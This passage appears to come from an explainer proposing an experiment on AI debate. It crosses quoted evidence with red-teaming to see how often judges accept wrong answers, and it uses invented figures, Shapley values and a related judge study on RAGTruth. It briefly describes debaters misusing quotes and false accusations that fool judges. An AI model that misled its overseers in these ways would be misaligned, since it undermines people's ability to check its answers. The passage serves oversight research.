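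All four conditions would use the same questions, debaters and judge. Debaters without an attacking model would use the same amount of computing power to write extra drafts of their speeches, so that red teaming couldn't get better results just from having more of it. The researchers would need to know the correct answers and would record both kinds of judge error. They would then repeat the experiment after training the debaters, because an untrained debater may not have learned to misuse a quote or an attack.

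The experiment would show whether the additions help each other. Suppose, as an invented example, that judges accept these shares of wrong answers:

| | No added red teaming | Added red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| **No evidence** | 40% | 32% |
| **Evidence** | 30% | 15% |

Evidence alone removes 10 percentage points of error, and red teaming alone removes 8. Together they remove 25 points, 7 more than the sum of their separate effects, and leave an error rate of 15 per cent rather than 22.

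The effect could go in either direction. An attack is more useful if the debater can prove it with a quote, and a judge who can check quotes is harder to fool with a false accusation. But a wider search finds more passages that look damaging out of context, and web search seems to have made Sparrow easier to attack on some subjects.

If each condition used different questions, the experiment would need about 1,300 wrong answers per condition to detect the 7-point effect with 80 per cent reliability. By comparison, Michael and colleagues collected 154 human debates in total. Using the same questions in all four conditions would reduce the number needed, but human judges would remember the questions they had already judged, so model judges are more practical for a first test.

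Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no debate experiment that varied both evidence and red teaming. The searches didn't cover the rest of the web, so an unpublished or less formal test may exist.

The closest match is *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), which tested a judge without any debaters. It used 166 answers from RAGTruth, a collection of AI-written answers in which people have marked unsupported claims. The experiment varied whether the judge saw the question, whether it saw the source, whether it received a list of specific requirements, and whether it was a language model or a more structured checking method. The researchers tested all 16 combinations on the same answers.

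They measured each factor's effect with its Shapley value, which is the factor's average contribution across all possible orders of adding the factors. In the invented example above, evidence removes 10 points of error if it comes first and 17 if it comes after red teaming, so its Shapley value is 13.5. Red teaming removes 8 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes after evidence, so its value is 11.5. The two values add up to the total improvement of 25 points.

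The evidence mainly determined which errors the language-model judge found. The list of requirements reduced false alarms but didn't help it find more errors. In a related test, the researchers gave the language model the structured method's map of the evidence as text. It then found 97.9 per cent of the errors but raised 5.5 times as many false alarms as when it had the full source. Extra evidence can therefore make a judge reject more good answers as well as more bad ones, even when no opponent has chosen the evidence to mislead it.
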